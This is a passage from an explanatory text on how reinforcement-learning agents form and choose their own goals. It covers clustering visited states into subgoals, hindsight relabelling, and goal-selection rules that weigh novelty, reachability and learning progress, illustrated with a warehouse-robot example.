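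The test environment had four rooms joined by doorways, with a key and a lock. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the key and 40 for then reaching the lock, and lost 2 for bumping into a wall. Rafati and Noelle first let it walk at random for 100 episodes of up to 200 steps each. A simple rule picked out the reward peaks, which occurred when the agent reached the key or the lock, and K-means grouped the other visited states.

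With K = 4, the centroids fell near the centres of the rooms, and the doorways lay on the boundaries between clusters. With K = 6, two of the rooms had two clusters each. With K = 8, one room had three clusters, two had two, and one had one. Each episode began at an arbitrary place in an arbitrary room, which probably helped by keeping any one room from dominating the memory, as the starting room does for a robot that always leaves from the same dock.

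They then trained both levels of the agent for 100,000 episodes while it continued to update its subgoals. It solved the task in more than 90% of episodes very early in training and in every episode after about the first 40,000. The choice of K made no significant difference. A single-level agent with a matching network learned to reach the key and then stayed near it.

The comparison is better evidence for having two levels than for finding subgoals by clustering. The state did not show whether the agent was carrying the key, so the single-level agent could not tell the two halves of the task apart, but the two-level agent could switch to a different subgoal after reaching the key. Rafati and Noelle did not report results for a two-level agent with the same outliers but randomly placed centroids. Such an agent might also have done well, since 4, 6 and 8 clusters all worked equally well.

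Rafati and Noelle also tested the method on the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent has to climb down ladders, avoid a moving skull, fetch a key and return to a door. In a first phase of 2.5 million steps, they trained the lower policy to reach locations on the screen. The subgoal procedure, run every 100,000 steps with K = 10, found the key, the doors, the ladders, the platforms and the rope. After they removed overlaps, 11 subgoals remained. In the second phase, after about 2 million steps, the agent regularly collected the maximum of 400 points. An earlier deep learning agent had never scored in this game.

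In both tests, the agent had a lot of help finding its subgoals. It identified the key and the lock as outliers because someone had already attached points to them. Without those points, the reward would have no peaks, so these subgoals are not self-generated in the strict sense. Rafati and Noelle also say they chose K = 4 because they knew the layout had four rooms. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the first locations to practise came from an edge-detection program, on the assumption that edges suggest objects and objects make good goals.

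The centroids depend much less on the reward, because when rewards are rare, transitions differ mainly in their states. Rafati and Noelle also mention detecting outliers by modelling how probable each state is and picking the improbable ones. That method would need no reward and amount to a novelty measure, but they tested a different one in the four rooms.

### From a centroid to a goal

A centroid is only a list of numbers. To make it a goal in the sense of Colas and colleagues, the program needs a goal-achievement function as well as a description. The usual choice is a distance threshold $\rho$:

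$$z_g = c_k, \qquad R_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d(s, c_k) < \rho \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Room D in the warehouse has its centroid at (3, 9). A threshold of 1 metre accepts only the middle square, 1.5 metres accepts nine squares, and 3 metres accepts the whole room. Changing the threshold changes the goal, even though its description stays the same. With the smallest threshold, the robot learns to go to the middle of the room, and with the largest it can stop just inside the door. Rafati and Noelle's agent had the looser kind of goal, since entering any state in a cluster counted as reaching its centroid.

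Robots can use the same method without any extrinsic reward. A designer normally has to specify what a robot should learn, a problem that *Experience-Based Generation of Maintenance and Achievement Goals on a Mobile Robot* (Merrick, Siddique and Rano, 2016) addressed. The robot first moved at random and recorded its states. A neural network then clustered these states one at a time, adding each to the closest existing cluster or starting a new one if the match was not good enough. The number of clusters doesn't have to be chosen in advance, but someone has to set a "vigilance" parameter that determines how good a match must be. In effect, the network also tests for novelty, since a state starts a new cluster only if it is unlike the states already clustered.

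Dhakan, Merrick and colleagues (2018), in *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types*, tested whether a robot could learn the goals this procedure had produced. They simulated a small two-wheeled robot in a walled arena 5 metres across. Its state consisted of nine numbers: two wheel speeds, its orientation, and six sensor readings, each 1 near an obstacle and 0 otherwise. The distance threshold for success was 0.9, so the robot failed if even one sensor reading was wrong, because that adds a distance of 1. It could still succeed with its orientation off by about 40 degrees if everything else matched.

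Twelve of the goals were centroids of states, which the researchers labelled with phrases such as "move backward at high speed". In each of ten trials, the robot had 25,000 steps to practise each one. It satisfied "move backward at high speed" on an average of 888 steps, but almost never satisfied goals that required a wall nearby, because most of the arena was open floor.

One of the twelve was impossible. Its description had obstacles at the right and front-left sensors but none at the front-right sensor between them, and Dhakan and colleagues could not imagine a position that would produce those readings. They suggest that either the clusters were too coarse, so the centroid mixed incompatible states, or the robot recorded faulty readings. K-means can also produce impossible centroids. If a robot drives around a block of shelves, the average of its positions is inside the shelves. Dhakan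 and colleagues propose moving such a centroid to the nearest valid values or ignoring very small clusters.

They also paired the same centroids with other goal-achievement functions. An approach goal rewards the robot for each step that brings it closer to the centroid while it is outside the threshold, and an avoidance goal rewards it for moving away. With the approach function, the robot earned a reward on about 37% of its steps even for the impossible centroid, because it can move towards a state it can never reach. Whether a centroid works as a goal therefore depends on the function paired with it.

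Another 22 goals came from clusters of changes between consecutive states, such as "increase speed of both wheels". The robot satisfied "achieve no change" on every one of its 25,000 steps, so it had nothing to learn from that goal. Another goal required one wheel's speed to rise by 2.0 in a single step, but the robot's actions could change it by at most 1.57.

All of these satisfy the formal definition of a goal, since each has a description and a test. But a cluster is useful to a learner only if the agent can reach both states that pass the test and states that fail it. The test must also apply to states not yet in memory, because the agent will meet new ones on the way. Clustering guarantees none of this, so someone has to check the results or program the agent to check them. Dhakan and colleagues checked by hand and left the invalid goals out of their later experiments.

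### Clusters that follow the agent's abilities

Two points on opposite sides of a long shelf may be only a metre apart on the map but twenty moves apart for the robot. K-means on coordinates would put them in the same cluster, and practising one side would teach the robot little about reaching the other. Duan, Cui and Zhu (2024), in *Exploring the Edges of Latent State Clusters for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, changed the meaning of distance before clustering. One network learns to predict how many steps, $D(s_1, s_2)$, the agent needs to get from one state to another. An encoder $\Psi$ then learns to satisfy

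$$\lVert \Psi(s_1) - \Psi(s_2) \rVert^2 \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\big[D(s_1, s_2) + D(s_2, s_1)\big].$$

States that the agent can easily travel between end up close together, and the two sides of the shelf move apart. The formula averages the two directions, so it cannot represent a trip that is easier one way than the other. If a robot needs 2 steps to roll down a ramp and 40 to get back up, both directions count as 21 steps.

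Duan and colleagues cluster the encoded states with a Gaussian mixture, which models each cluster as a bell-shaped cloud of probability around a centroid. The probability of an encoded state $z$ is

$$p(z) = \sum_{i} \beta_i\, \mathcal{N}(z \mid c_i, \sigma),$$

where $\beta_i$ is the weight of cluster $i$, $c_i$ is its centroid and $\sigma$ is the width that all the clusters share. The program draws 1,000 points from this mixture and keeps the least probable ones as candidate goals. With a single cluster in one dimension, a point two widths from the centroid is about 14% as probable as the centroid itself, and a point three widths away is about 1% as probable. The candidates therefore tend to lie at the edges of clusters. The agent should be able to reach them, because it can travel easily within a cluster, and unexplored territory should be close by.

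The centroid's role is thus almost the opposite of its role in Rafati and Noelle's algorithm. It marks the middle of what the agent already knows, and the goals lie at the cluster's outer edge. The agent need not have visited these goals, since the program draws them from the mixture and then decodes them. The program uses a learned model of the environment to simulate attempts to reach them, and favours those from which further exploration looks most valuable.

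Duan and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks: two mazes, a walking robot, a robot arm that stacks three blocks, and a robotic hand that turns a block or a pen. The agents set their own goals during training and were given the test goals only afterwards. The researchers compared the method with one that picked rarely visited states as goals and another that picked the goals its model rated best for exploration. It beat both on every task except the simpler maze, where all three performed about equally. Changing the number of clusters made little difference, as in the four-room test.

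A version that chose at random among the edge states also did well on all the tasks, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from limiting the choice to edge states. This version did better than the full method on the block-turning task, where the full method often chose states in which the block had fallen out of the hand, because its estimates rated them as good places to explore from. These states were novel and reachable, but the agent learned little from them about turning the block.

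### Clustering changes instead of states

Machado and Bowling (2016), in *Learning Purposeful Behaviour in the Absence of Rewards*, grouped features that change together. For example, when an agent happens to leave a building, the light, the temperature and the ground under it all change at once. Turning each change into a goal would give the agent three goals for a single event. Grouping the changes is meant to give it one goal, which amounts to being outside.

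The agent moves at random and stores the difference between each state description and the one before it, $\phi(s_t) - \phi(s_{t-1})$. It then applies singular value decomposition, a method from linear algebra that finds the main directions in which a set of data varies. Each direction $e$, which they call an eigenpurpose, becomes a goal with the reward

$$r_t = e^\top \big(\phi(s_t) - \phi(s_{t-1})\big).$$

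The reward is large when the latest change resembles the direction $e$. The agent also learns a second policy for $-r_t$, so if one policy takes it out of the building, the other brings it back in. Each policy runs until the agent can make no more progress. Machado and Bowling proved that there is always at least one state where the policy stops, so it can always end, which was not guaranteed for the impossible centroid on the mobile robot.

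One test of the method used a ring of 4,096 positions with no rewards, where the agent could only step left or right. In 1,000 steps of random movement, the agent got an average of 29 positions from its start. After one round of learning, it could use its new policies as single actions and got an average of 169 positions away. After five rounds, it averaged 299. These averages cover 30 runs that varied widely, with standard deviations larger than the averages in every round after learning began. The ring is also an easy case, since an agent that keeps going in one direction will get further than one that keeps changing direction.

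The goals the agent learned depended on how its position was described. Machado and Bowling gave the agent each position as a 12-digit binary number, and it learned goals such as flipping a particular digit. Stepping from 7 to 8 changes four digits at once, from 0111 to 1000, while stepping from 8 to 9 changes only one. If they had used an ordinary number, every step except the one that wraps round would have changed it by plus or minus 1, and the main goals would have been "go right" and "go left", even with the same ring and algorithm. When Machado and Bowling hid the last three binary digits, the agent found fewer goals because it could no longer observe changes in those digits.

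### Goals that ignore part of the state

If a goal is defined by a distance threshold on the whole state, the agent has to reproduce everything in that state. Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026) argue in *Going Beyond State-Reaching* that most methods make this mistake. A robot that has just learned to pick up a cup from a cluttered table should count later pickups as successes even if the other objects have moved. If its goal includes the position of every object, it needs a separate goal for every arrangement of the table.

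Several earlier methods turn novel states into goals. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, describes one that treats states reached by a novelty-seeking policy as new nodes in a graph, each representing a region of states. Bagaria and colleagues also start from novelty, but they look for the part of the state responsible for it. After each period of exploration, their program checks whether the highest novelty was more than one standard deviation above the running average. If so, it compares the most novel state, $s_N$, with less novel states from around the same time.

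In the simpler version, the program replaces one feature of $s_N$ at a time with its value from a less novel state and measures the novelty again. Suppose a warehouse robot lifts a parcel for the first time, in a room with a wall clock, and this state has a novelty of 0.8. Putting the parcel back on the floor would lower the novelty to 0.2, but setting the clock to an earlier time would lower it only to 0.79, so the program keeps the parcel and discards the clock. This works only if the features contribute to novelty more or less independently, so for complex images Bagaria and colleagues use a method that estimates each pixel's contribution using the novelty network.

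The goal is then a classifier, a function that answers yes or no for any state:

$$g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathcal{D}\big(h(s_N), h(s)\big) < \xi \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $h$ extracts only the relevant features, $\mathcal{D}$ measures how much they differ and $\xi$ is a threshold. The formula applies the distance threshold again, this time to part of the state. All the states that pass this test form the group. The program doesn't cluster states, because it has only one example to work from.

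Bagaria and colleagues compared their agent with three others on a grid of rooms with a key, a simulated taxi and *Montezuma's Revenge*, and it had the best final score on all three. One of the others discovered goals the same way but compared entire images. It did better than an agent with only a novelty bonus on the key task, and worse on the other two. The image comparison was extremely strict, requiring the squared differences across all pixels to total less than 0.01, so a looser comparison of whole images might have narrowed the gap.

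In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a typical classifier accepted about 71 states. One accepted any state with the player in a certain part of the screen, regardless of the room, score or number of lives. Another required the player to pick up a key with exactly one life left, apparently because the agent happened to have one life left when it discovered that goal. Some depended on enemies whose movements the agent could not control. The agent used its goals to earn the game's points, so they are subgoals, but the novelty test would work without points.

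### Groups that come from behaviour

In these methods, the agent first collects states and then looks for groups or features in them. An agent can also learn to behave in ways that create distinct groups. DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need", gives its policy a randomly chosen skill number $z$ as an input. A second network, $q$, tries to guess the number from the states the agent visits, and the reward is

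$$r_t = \log q(z \mid \phi_t) - \log \pi(a_t \mid \phi_t, z).$$

The left-hand term rewards the agent for visiting states that reveal its skill number, so different skills take it to different parts of the state space. The right-hand term keeps its actions varied. The agent never stores a target state, and its closest equivalent to a goal-achievement function is the second network's guess of the skill number.

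In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) compared DIAYN and 19 other intrinsic rewards with recordings from nine fruit flies. They trained each agent in a detailed simulation of a fly's body, with no extrinsic reward, and tested it on a virtual version of the ball on which the real flies had walked in the dark. Activity in one region of a fly's brain predicts with 66.5% accuracy whether the fly will turn left or right 8 to 15 seconds later. Activity in the DIAYN agent's network predicted the agent's turns with 82.1% accuracy. DIAYN also came closest to matching the range of left and right preferences among the flies, when a different skill represented each fly. Nine of the 20 methods produced agents that never turned or turned in only one direction.

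DIAYN was the best match overall, although its turns were much easier to predict than a fly's. Every agent could use only seven ready-made movements, such as walking forward, turning hard left and grooming, so the skills could differ only in how they combined these. The results support DIAYN over several novelty and curiosity rewards as a model of how flies explore, but the experiment did not test whether flies remember places, group them and return to them as goals.

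### How the state description limits the goals

Every method of forming goals works on a description of the state that someone has chosen or trained. If the robot's state contains only its own position, all its goals are places. It may push a trolley across the warehouse every night, but it cannot form the goal of having the trolley in the loading bay. If the designer adds the trolley's position to the state, that goal becomes possible without any change to the clustering program.

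Even the choice of units affects the clusters. Suppose the state consists of a position in metres and a temperature in degrees, and part of the warehouse is a cold store. Two points 1 metre apart on either side of the cold store's door, at 5 and 20 degrees, are about 15 units apart, while two warm points at opposite ends of an aisle are only 8 units apart. K-means will tend to separate cold places from warm ones, and the robot's goals will include being somewhere cold. If the designer records the temperature in tens of degrees, the points at the door are only 1.8 units apart, and the clusters will mostly follow the floor plan.

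The mobile robot had a similar limitation. Dhakan and colleagues divided its orientation into nine steps of about 0.7 radians each. One cluster of changes described a right turn of 0.1 radians, which the robot could not detect, so it never achieved that goal. Finer steps would have made the turn detectable, but they would also have multiplied the number of states and slowed learning drastically. In later experiments, the researchers removed orientation from the state, so no goal could require the robot to face a certain way.

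A designer can leave more of this to learning, as Duan and colleagues did with their encoder and Bagaria and colleagues with their choice of features. *Autonomous Generation of Sub-goals for Lifelong Learning in Robots* (2025) proposes that a robot link its goals to categories it has learned to perceive in other settings, so that earlier learning supplies new subgoals. But what the agent can learn to distinguish still depends on what it starts with. Bagaria and colleagues got their candidate features from image-processing programs biased towards objects, and for the most complex images they used one that other researchers had trained to pick out objects.

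## Choosing a goal and learning to reach it

Once the agent has a list of goals, it has to choose one and learn how to reach it. These tasks depend on each other, because the agent learns only from what it attempts, and it learns little from attempting a goal far beyond its abilities. Many methods therefore learn a single estimate of how easily the agent can get from any state to any goal, and use it both to choose the next goal and to guide the agent toward it.

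### A value for every state and goal

The goal-conditioned value function, written $V(s,g)$, is the return the agent can expect if it starts in state $s$ and pursues goal $g$. The reward comes from the agent's own program. When the warehouse robot sets out for room C, the program applies the goal-achievement function to each new state and gives a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 before that. If arrival ends the attempt, the value is

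$$V(s,g) = \mathbb{E}[\gamma^{\tau}],$$

where $\tau$ is the number of moves the robot takes to arrive. An attempt that never arrives counts as 0. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a goal that the robot always reaches in 22 moves has a value of 0.8, and one that always takes 91 moves has a value of 0.4. A goal that takes 22 moves but that the robot reaches only half the time also has a value of 0.4. The value thus combines how likely the robot is to arrive with how soon, which makes it a convenient measure of reachability.

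The robot can learn these values one move at a time. A state that already satisfies the goal has a value of 1, and any other state has the value

$$V(s,g) = \gamma \max_a \mathbb{E}[V(s',g)],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. A square one move from the goal gets a value of 0.99, a square two moves away gets 0.98, and so on back to the charging dock. To reach the goal, the robot picks the action with the highest expected value at each step.

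In *Universal Value Function Approximators* (2015), Schaul, Horgan and colleagues presented a single network that estimates these values by converting the state and the goal into separate lists of numbers and combining the lists.

This works only if the robot has reached some goals. If it always misses, every reward is 0 and the robot learns no difference in value between actions.

### Learning from missed attempts

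*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the solution with a hockey player who misses the net on the right. An ordinary learning algorithm learns only that the shot failed. But the shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so it is a good example of how to hit that spot.

Their program stores each move of an attempt with the goal the agent was pursuing. It then stores the move again with a different goal, such as the state in which the attempt ended, and recalculates the reward. If the robot aimed for room D and ended up in room C, the second copy records a successful trip to room C. The second copy is valid because the goal affects which actions the robot takes but not what those actions do. The method requires an off-policy learning algorithm, which can learn about one goal from actions the agent took in pursuit of another.

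Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested relabelling on a row of $n$ bits. The agent could flip one bit at a time and received a reward of −1 at every step until the row matched a target pattern. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, so an agent acting at random will practically never succeed. A standard deep learning agent solved the task only up to 13 bits, while the same agent with relabelling solved it up to 50. A novelty bonus would not help much here, because the agent already reaches plenty of new patterns and there are too many to visit.

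Other experiments trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a spot out of its reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The agent without relabelling learned none of these tasks, and a bonus based on visit counts produced some progress only on sliding. With relabelling, the agent learned all three almost perfectly, though half the training attempts at lifting began with the box already in the gripper, which made that task easier to learn.

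Relabelling worked best when the substitute goals were states that the agent reached later in the same attempt, with four or eight goals for each move. States picked at random from its whole history worked worst. Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried rewarding the agent for moving the object closer to the target, and to their surprise it then failed every task, with or without relabelling. In some runs it learned not to touch the box, since a clumsy push could move the box the wrong way and reduce its reward. When they transferred the lifting policy to a real robot, it succeeded in 2 of 5 trials, and in all 5 after they retrained it with small errors in the box's position.

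Relabelling can also mislead the agent when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose a lift takes the robot to one of four floors at random, whatever the robot does, so the true chance of reaching floor 2 is 0.25. Every attempt that the program relabels with "floor 2" ended on floor 2, so relabelled attempts alone would suggest a chance of 1. Mixing them equally with the original attempts gives 0.625, which is still too high. *ARCHER* (2018) compares this kind of error to hindsight bias in people, who overestimate how likely an event was once they know it happened.

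### Uniform choice and the most novel goal

The researchers chose the robot arm's targets. An agent without an assigned task has to choose its own goals, and the simplest rule is to pick a stored state at random. *GRIMGEP* (Kovač, Laversanne-Finot and Oudeyer, 2020) points out that memory tends to contain mostly states near the agent's starting point. In the four-room warehouse, the robot has made 10,000 visits to squares in room A, 2,250 in room B, 225 in room C and 25 in room D. Picking one of these visits at random would send it to room A 80% of the time and to room D 0.2% of the time. Picking one of the four clusters at random would send it to each room 25% of the time, but half its attempts would still go to the two rooms it knows best.

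The obvious correction is to favour novel goals. Go-Explore favoured rarely visited states, and one version returned to them by resetting the simulator instead of learning how to reach them. Skew-Fit, a 2020 method from Vitchyr Pong and colleagues, learns how probable each stored image is and makes improbable images more likely to become goals. If the warehouse robot chose rooms in inverse proportion to their visits, it would aim for room D on 89% of its attempts.

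Suppose, though, that from the dock the four rooms have values of 0.95, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.02. Room D's value of 0.02 would fit a robot that gets there on one attempt in twenty, after 91 moves. On the other nineteen attempts it probably ends up somewhere in rooms A to C. Hu, Chang and colleagues (2023) describe this problem in *Planning Goals for Exploration*, using a maze where a novice agent sent to an unseen area may end up in a part it has already explored. They add that even a successful trip can be a waste if the novel state is a dead end, because many agents explore further after arriving.

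Hu and colleagues therefore score a goal by where the agent would actually end up if it tried to reach it. Their program simulates the attempt in a learned model of the environment and picks the goal with the highest

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^E(s_T)\big],$$

where $s_T$ is the final state of the attempt and $V^E$ estimates how much novelty the agent would find by exploring from there. The chosen goal can even be physically impossible, provided that trying to reach it takes the agent somewhere useful. This makes the choice depend on the learned model, which has to predict the results of attempts in places the agent hardly knows.

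### Intermediate difficulty

Another rule is to choose goals that are neither too easy nor too hard. Tarbouriech, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Multi-Goal Exploration*, made this precise with a rule called AdaGoal:

$$g = \arg\max_{g} \mathcal{E}(g) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{D}(g) \le L.$$

Here $\mathcal{D}(g)$ is an optimistic estimate of how many moves the goal is from the start, and $\mathcal{E}(g)$ bounds the error in what the agent has learned about reaching it. The limit $L$ rules out goals that are too far away, and the agent passes over goals it has mastered because little error remains. The agent stops when the largest remaining error is at most $\varepsilon$.

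For an environment with $S$ states and $A$ actions, Tarbouriech and colleagues proved that the agent needs at most about $L^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Doubling the distance limit $L$ therefore multiplies the bound by eight. No method can do much better in the worst case. The proof assumes that the agent can always return to its start with a single action. Without that assumption, learning takes exponentially longer in some environments.

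The version of AdaGoal for neural networks trains several value networks and picks the goal on which they disagree most. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *DISCOVER*, combine this disagreement, $\sigma$, with the networks' average estimate, $V$. Their agent also has a target $g^*$ that someone has assigned, and it chooses among states it has already reached by maximising

$$\alpha\big[V(s_0,g) + \beta\sigma(s_0,g)\big] + (1-\alpha)\big[V(g,g^*) + \beta\sigma(g,g^*)\big].$$

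The left-hand bracket favours goals that the agent can reach from its start $s_0$, but not yet reliably, and the right-hand bracket favours goals that seem to lead towards the target. The program raises $\alpha$ when the agent fails too often and lowers it when the agent succeeds too often. A success rate of about 50% worked best, in line with earlier work.

These goals are subgoals because they serve an assigned target, and the experiments show what an agent loses without one. Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested the method on mazes with two to six dimensions. Agents that used only reachability and novelty succeeded in two dimensions but failed in more than three, while the full method solved mazes with up to six. If each dimension has ten positions, a plane has 100 cells and a six-dimensional space has a million, and only an agent with a target has grounds to ignore most of them.

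An intermediate success rate also doesn't guarantee that there is anything to learn. If a storeroom door opens at random on half of all attempts, the robot's success rate will stay at 50% however long it practises, so by this rule the storeroom would always remain an ideal goal.

### Learning progress and GRIMGEP

A rule based on learning progress would drop the storeroom, because the robot never gets better at entering it. But progress is harder to measure than success. If the robot compares its last ten attempts at the door with the ten before, the two success rates will differ by an average of 0.18 through chance alone. More attempts per goal would give a clearer signal, but the robot can't make dozens of attempts at each of thousands of goals. It can instead pool the results of similar goals, or predict progress for goals it has not practised. *MAGELLAN* (2025) takes the second approach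 with up to 100,000 goals.

GRIMGEP pools goals by clustering. Kovač and colleagues designed it for agents that see only camera images, and for the noisy-television problem in particular. Their program repeats these steps whenever it needs a goal:

1. Group all the images the agent has seen, using features from a network that other researchers had trained to detect objects.
2. Assign past attempts to these groups according to the goal of each attempt, and score how closely the final image matched the goal.
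3. Calculate the learning progress of each group.
4. Choose a group, favouring those with more progress.
5. Choose a novel image from that group as the goal.

If $h_i$ is a group's average score in period $i$ and the record covers the last $l$ periods, the progress is the difference between the average scores of the two halves:

$$\text{ALP} = \left| \frac{1}{l/2}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{older half}} h_i - \frac{1}{l/2}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{newer half}} h_i \right|.$$

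Absolute learning progress (ALP) is the size of the change in a group's average score, whether the score rises or falls. A group whose average score rises from 0.2 to 0.5 has an ALP of 0.3, and so does one whose score falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The agent therefore goes back to practise skills it is losing. The average score for television images stays low and nearly constant, so their ALP is close to 0.

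Kovač and colleagues tested this in a simulated building with three rooms and 14 objects. The agent started in a room with a television. If the agent turned it on, the screen showed a random photograph from a set of 50,000 and had a 10% chance of changing at each step, so the agent could almost never reproduce a particular picture. The test goals were 20 images that showed every object except the television. The score, from 0 to 1, measured how well the objects in the agent's final view matched those in the goal image. They ran each method 15 times.

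| How the agent chose novel goals | Score alone | Score with GRIMGEP | Television goals alone | Television goals with GRIMGEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit counts | 0.147 | 0.477 | 79.6% | 10.1% |
| Skew-Fit, weaker preference for novelty | 0.332 | 0.516 | 45.0% | 10.1% |
| Skew-Fit, stronger preference for novelty | 0.369 | 0.537 | 23.2% | 14.6% |

Without GRIMGEP, the agents also forgot things they had learned, as they spent more and more of their practice on the television. Oddly, Skew-Fit chose fewer television goals when its preference for novelty was stronger, but results with the weaker preference varied a lot between runs.

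A further test separated the effects of clustering and learning progress. When the program chose groups at random, the agent still did not choose too many television goals, because clustering had sorted the television's thousands of pictures into a limited number of groups. But many of the other groups consisted of views of the clock that the agent faced at the start, and the agent rarely got far from it. When the program chose groups by learning progress, the agent went into the other rooms. Kovač and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, and it depended on the ready-made object detector, which suits realistic scenes.

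Learning progress can miss achievable goals just beyond what the robot can already do. If the robot has failed every attempt to reach room D, its progress there is 0, the same as for an impossible goal. GRIMGEP partly avoids this by pooling goal images into groups, so success with one image can raise the progress of the whole group.

### Novelty and reachability together

A rule that multiplies novelty by reachability needs no record of improvement. For the four rooms, it gives these scores:

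| Room | Novelty | Reachability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.048 |
| B | 0.105 | 0.8 | 0.084 |
| C | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.133 |
| D | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The robot would choose room D based on novelty alone and room A based on reachability alone, but the product of the two is highest for room C. As the robot practises going to room C, the room becomes less novel and the robot gets closer to the door of room D. Suppose that after a few weeks it has visited each square in room C an average of 100 times and the room's reachability has risen to 0.8. Room C then scores 0.08. If the reachability of room D has meanwhile risen to 0.3 and the robot has still hardly been there, room D scores about 0.3 and becomes the next goal.

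Adding the two quantities with equal weights, instead of multiplying them, gives room D a score of 1.02, room A 1.00 and room C only 0.73. Reducing the weight on novelty by a few per cent puts room A first, but no choice of weights puts room C first. The sum can give a high score to a goal that is extremely good in one respect and hopeless in the other, whereas the product gives a low score to any goal that is very familiar or almost unreachable.

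The agent can also estimate how well it knows the way from visit counts alone. Sotirchos, Ajanović and Kober (2026), in *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, define the familiarity of a route as

$$F = \prod_i \frac{N_i}{N_i + 1},$$

where $N_i$ is the number of visits to the $i$th state on the way. A route of ten states with 9 visits each has a familiarity of 0.35, and with 99 visits each it has 0.90. Their program discards states with very familiar routes and then, among those left, favours states that are less novel. Like DISCOVER, it uses the chosen states as steps towards an assigned task.

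### Proto-goals

In *Scaling Goal-based Exploration via Pruning Proto-goals*, Bagaria, Jiang and colleagues (2023) use novelty and reachability one after the other. A short list of goals written by hand limits what the agent can learn, so they propose that a designer supply a vast set of candidate goals, called proto-goals, and let the agent find the useful ones.

A proto-goal is any yes-or-no test of what happens in a single step. For a game that displays messages, the designer might include a proto-goal for every word that could appear. The designer has to know that messages matter, but not how to win the game.

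The program removes a candidate if the agent has never observed it, can't reach it or can't control it. To judge the last two, it estimates values for two policies. One earns 1 when the proto-goal occurs and so seeks it, while the other earns −1 and so avoids it. The program treats a proto-goal as unreachable if the seeking policy has a very low value from every state in a sample of the agent's memory. A proto-goal is uncontrollable if

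$$\mathbb{E}_s[V_{\text{seek}}(s,g)] - \mathbb{E}_s[-V_{\text{avoid}}(s,g)] < \tau_2,$$

where $\tau_2$ is a small threshold. For example, suppose the candidates for the warehouse robot include "the trolley is in the loading bay" and "it is daylight". The robot might get 0.6 for the trolley when it seeks that outcome and 0.05 when it avoids it, a difference of 0.55. Daylight comes equally often either way, so the difference is 0 and the program removes it.

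To choose among the remaining goals, the program draws several at random, with novel goals more likely, and picks the one with the highest value from the agent's current state. Drawing more goals biases the choice towards easy ones. If the warehouse robot draws two rooms in proportion to their novelty and picks the more reachable, it goes to room D 45% of the time and to room C 35% of the time. With ten draws, it goes to room A or B two-thirds of the time, because the sample usually includes at least one of them. To limit this bias, Bagaria and colleagues sort goals into categories by how long they typically take, choose a category at random, and compare goals only within it.

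Once the agent succeeds at each of two goals more than 60% of the time, the program also adds a new candidate goal that requires both at once, such as being at the door and having the key.

In a simulated taxi task on a grid of 25 squares, the designer's set had 34 proto-goals, one for each possible location of the taxi, the passenger and the destination. The agent first kept goals about the taxi's location and later added goals about the passenger's. It never kept any about the destination, which it could not change. The agent learned the task faster than one that explored by occasionally choosing random actions.

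The larger tests used *MiniHack*, a set of puzzles in which the agent had to push boulders into a river to make a bridge. There were thousands of possible messages, and the word "water" became a goal because it appeared when a boulder or the player fell into the river. The agent later combined "boulder" and "water" into one goal. The agent did better than the same learning system without proto-goals on every version, including one with a wider river and deadly lava.

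In *Baba Is You*, a game in which players change the rules by moving words, the agent had to push a word into place to create a way of winning and then touch the right object. It solved the puzzle within 200 million frames. Agent57, a strong agent that gets bonuses for novelty, did not solve it in that time, although it eventually made progress with careful tuning. Agent57 also lacked the designer's guidance that the positions of words and objects mattered, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of pruning.

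The proto-goal agent also had a task. It counted the game's reward when scoring goals, and it spent a share of its training pursuing that reward directly. In *Baba Is You*, a 10% share worked best. When Bagaria and colleagues reduced the share to zero, the agent never won the puzzle in tests.

### SUN

In September 2026, Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, proposed a rule that multiplies reachability and novelty for every candidate. SUN is short for "SUccessor-to-Novelty". From its current state $s_t$, the agent chooses

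$$g_t = \arg\max_{g \in \mathcal{C}_t} \frac{V(s_t, g)}{n_g},$$

where $\mathcal{C}_t$ is a random sample of states from its memory and $n_g$ is the number of visits to the goal. The value network learns with hindsight relabelling. Novelty here is $1/n_g$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, so it falls faster with each visit. In the warehouse, the scores become 0.002, 0.009, 0.044 and 0.02, and room C still wins.

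Exact counts don't work for continuous positions, so for each stored state, the program counts how many others lie within a fixed distance. It updates these counts whenever it adds a state to memory, so looking one up takes almost no computation. This helps because the agent may have to compare many candidates several times in one episode.

Since $V(s,g)$ is the average of $\gamma^\tau$, a high value guarantees a certain chance of arriving soon. Arrivals after more than $n$ moves can add at most $\gamma^{n+1}$ to the average, so

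$$\Pr[\tau \le n] \ge V(s,g) - \gamma^{n+1}.$$

If a goal has a value of 0.4 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent has at least a 27% chance of reaching it within 200 moves. A goal the agent can't reach has a value of 0, so its score is 0 however novel it is. These guarantees hold for the true values, which the network only approximates.

The formula has no weight for the designer to set, but the choice of discount factor $\gamma$ has much the same effect. A room that the robot always reaches in 389 moves has a value of 0.02 with $\gamma = 0.99$ and 0.68 with $\gamma = 0.999$. If the designer chooses the higher $\gamma$, the agent sets itself more distant goals.

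SUN also lets the agent give up on a goal in the middle of an episode. The value of a goal should rise as the agent approaches it. The agent therefore drops the goal at any step where

$$V(s_t, g) < V(s_{\text{sel}}, g),$$

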